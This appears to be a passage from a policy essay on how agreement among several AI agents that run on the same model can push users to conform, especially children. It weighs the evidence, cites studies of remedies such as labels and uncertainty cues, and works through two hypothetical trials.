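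The comparison with a rational user shows whether users give too much weight to agreement among the agents. This matters because such agreement can also help users accept good advice. Suppose the agents disagree with users 100 times and are right in 80 of those cases. If agreement among the agents makes users switch 6 percentage points more often, whether the agents are right or wrong, it produces 4.8 extra right answers and 1.2 extra wrong ones. Removing that agreement would make users less accurate overall, and would be worthwhile only if a wrong switch did more than four times as much harm as a right switch did good.

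However, the rational benchmark should not be used to blame users. If an interface presents three copies of one model under different names, it gives users the false impression that the copies are independent, and the developer is responsible for correcting that impression.

Private and lasting changes in judgment are generally more worrying than public compliance, because people carry them into later decisions. The Commission similarly treats long-lasting or irreversible harm as typically significant, and brief, reversible effects as less so unless they happen often. But compliance alone can cause harm when people act immediately. Someone who transfers their savings to avoid contradicting a group of agents has lost the money even if they change their mind an hour later.

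The supplement results also show why a test should measure actions as well as beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to commit money to a supplement, but less likely to become surer of their preference.

The amount of harm depends on what the false belief is about and how many people encounter it. A rough estimate of the number of mistakes is

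extra wrong answers = users × wrong agreed answers per user × net effect

If a million users each see two wrong answers a year that all the agents agree on, and this agreement raises the share they accept by 3 percentage points, they will accept 60,000 more wrong answers a year. With 5,000 users, the increase is 300. But accepting 300 wrong answers about whether a feverish baby needs a doctor could easily matter more than accepting 60,000 about vitamins. Pupils who have to use a school's app also can't avoid exposure as easily as adults who chose to download a quiz.

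Comparing the agents' influence with that of human peers helps in choosing between alternatives. If classmates sway a child twice as much as AI tutors do, replacing the tutors with group work might increase the pressure. But intervention should not depend on the agents being more influential than people, because one company can put the same agreeing agents in front of millions of children and change the agents' behaviour overnight, while a classmate reaches only one classroom.

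Finally, an identifiable group may resist less than other people do. This can justify protecting that group without changing the product for everyone, but it requires a test of the difference between groups. Country can matter as well as age. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, but in only 5 of 12 between Britain and the United States, so a British trial is weak evidence that a product is safe in India.

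### Acting before the evidence is strong

The case for precaution is strongest with children. The Commission argues that risks acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children, and that precaution is particularly warranted when evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant. Research is also slower than AI development. By the time a trial has compared several hundred children and adults, the company may have replaced the model, and children may have formed beliefs they will take years to question.

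The main argument against restrictions is that they can also deprive children of benefits. A pupil who has nobody at home to explain fractions may benefit a great deal from an AI tutor, even one that is sometimes wrong. The Commission itself lists AI systems that support children's learning among its examples of what falls outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The direct evidence is also thin, so a broad restriction would have to rest largely on small experiments with robots and dolls.

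Health tools present a similar conflict for adults. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, three advisers sometimes made people more accurate than a single adviser did. If a panel of medical agents had the same effect, removing it to prevent conformity could lead to more mistakes.

The best compromise is to require stronger evidence for measures with greater downsides. A developer could reasonably tell children that three tutors are copies of one model without waiting for a trial, because doing so takes little effort, removes no useful information and is easy to reverse. The developer would need evidence that the tutors do more harm than good before withdrawing them.

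Developers of products for children could also accept the burden of proof. Acting only when a trial finds a harmful effect may be enough for an adult quiz, but the developer of a children's tutor could be expected to show that any effect of agreement is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Showing this is demanding but feasible if the margin is about 5 points.

### Which remedies have been tested

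Labeling a source as AI has done little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI model wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. Most people believed the label they saw. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. Labeling Bocian and colleagues' virtual characters as AI also made little difference.

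These null results matter for policy because the Commission expects visible labels on chatbots to reduce both deception and harmful distortion of people's opinions. Labels can clearly help with deception, and people have good reason to want to know what they are talking to. But the reminders that California and New York require should not count as a remedy for influence until someone shows that they reduce it.

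Warnings can reduce an AI's influence, but that isn't always helpful. A warning that portrayed ChatGPT as politically biased made it less effective at correcting people's misconceptions. A warning that agents "can make mistakes" could have the same problem if it makes people distrust right and wrong answers equally.

The evidence is better for cues that express uncertainty about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker, non-significant effects.

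Participants in that study saw only one source. It is unknown whether three uncertain agents would still seem convincing because they agree. The cues also help only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, because copies that are all confidently wrong would give the user no warning.

A visible dissenter reduces conformity in several of the experiments on robots and text agents, but it can also lead people to reject good advice or adopt the dissenter's mistake. A developer should therefore show disagreement when it exists rather than script an agent to disagree every time. One way is to add a model that makes different errors and let users see when its answer differs. A trial could then check whether people give up fewer correct answers without losing as many useful corrections.

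Showing copies of one model as a single source addresses the cause most directly, but no experiment appears to have tested it with AI agents. A simple trial would give everyone the same three messages and randomly vary how the screen presents them:

- three named agents, with no information about how they are related
- three named agents, with a notice that all of them run on the same model
- one agent that sends all three messages

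If the notice works, the second group should respond much like the third. If the second group still responds like the first, the developer should merge the agents.

Another promising option is to ask users to write down their own answer before they see the agents' answers. This greatly reduced errors in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with people. It would be easy to add to a quiz or homework app, although it might also make users stick to wrong answers.

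### Two hypothetical results

Suppose a company runs a homework app for 12- to 14-year-olds in which three AI tutors, all running on the same model, answer each question. A preregistered trial randomly assigns 1,200 pupils to answer alone, see one tutor or see three tutors that share the same text. When the tutors are wrong, pupils give up 20 percent of their correct first answers with one tutor and 29 percent with three.

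A second company is testing a chat for adults in which three agents discuss eating habits. In a study of 60 people, half chat with the agents and half answer alone. On a 100-point scale, those who chat move 6 points further towards the agents' view that breakfast is important.

The criteria give different answers for the two products:

| Criterion | Homework app | Eating-habits chat |
|---|---|---|
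| Net effect of agreement | 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 12) | Unknown, because nobody chatted with a single agent |
| Excess over a rational user | Copies add no evidence, so pupils give agreement too much weight | Unknown, because the agents gave new arguments |
| Private or lasting change | 6 of the 9 points remain when pupils answer again after the tutors leave | Not measured |
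| Harm if the belief is false | Pupils learn wrong answers and lose marks | Slight for most people |
| Human comparison | None | None |
| Exposure | 400,000 pupils, many required to use the app | 500 volunteers |
| Weaker resistance in a group | All users are children, but nobody tested adults | People under 25 moved significantly and older people did not, but nobody tested the difference |

The homework result justifies a design change if the change does not lead pupils to reject too many right answers. Suppose the tutors are right in 70 of every 100 disagreements with pupils, and showing three of them makes pupils accept right answers only 1 percentage point more often. For every 100 disagreements, pupils then accept 0.7 more right answers and 2.7 more wrong ones because the tutors agree. The company should present the copies as one tutor, which keeps every explanation and removes only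 the appearance of independent support.

The missing comparisons don't change that decision, because the display would be misleading even if adults or classmates influenced pupils as much as the tutors do. But the result doesn't justify banning the app, because a ban also depends on whether pupils learn more with one tutor than alone, which the trial would have to show. The company could introduce the new display in a random half of schools first, to check that it reduces wrong answers and doesn't make pupils ignore right answers.

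The eating-habits result justifies only a further study, not a warning on the chat. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, and the whole shift could come from the agents' arguments rather than from conformity pressure. The apparent effect of age could easily be due to chance.

The next study should compare three agents with one agent giving the same arguments, and ask for people's opinions again after the chat ends. If opinions vary about as much as they did in the first study, detecting a 3-point effect of agreement would take about 175 people per group. Until the results are in, the company can keep the chat open to its 500 volunteers but should not add topics such as medicines or extreme diets, where a wrong belief could do serious harm.
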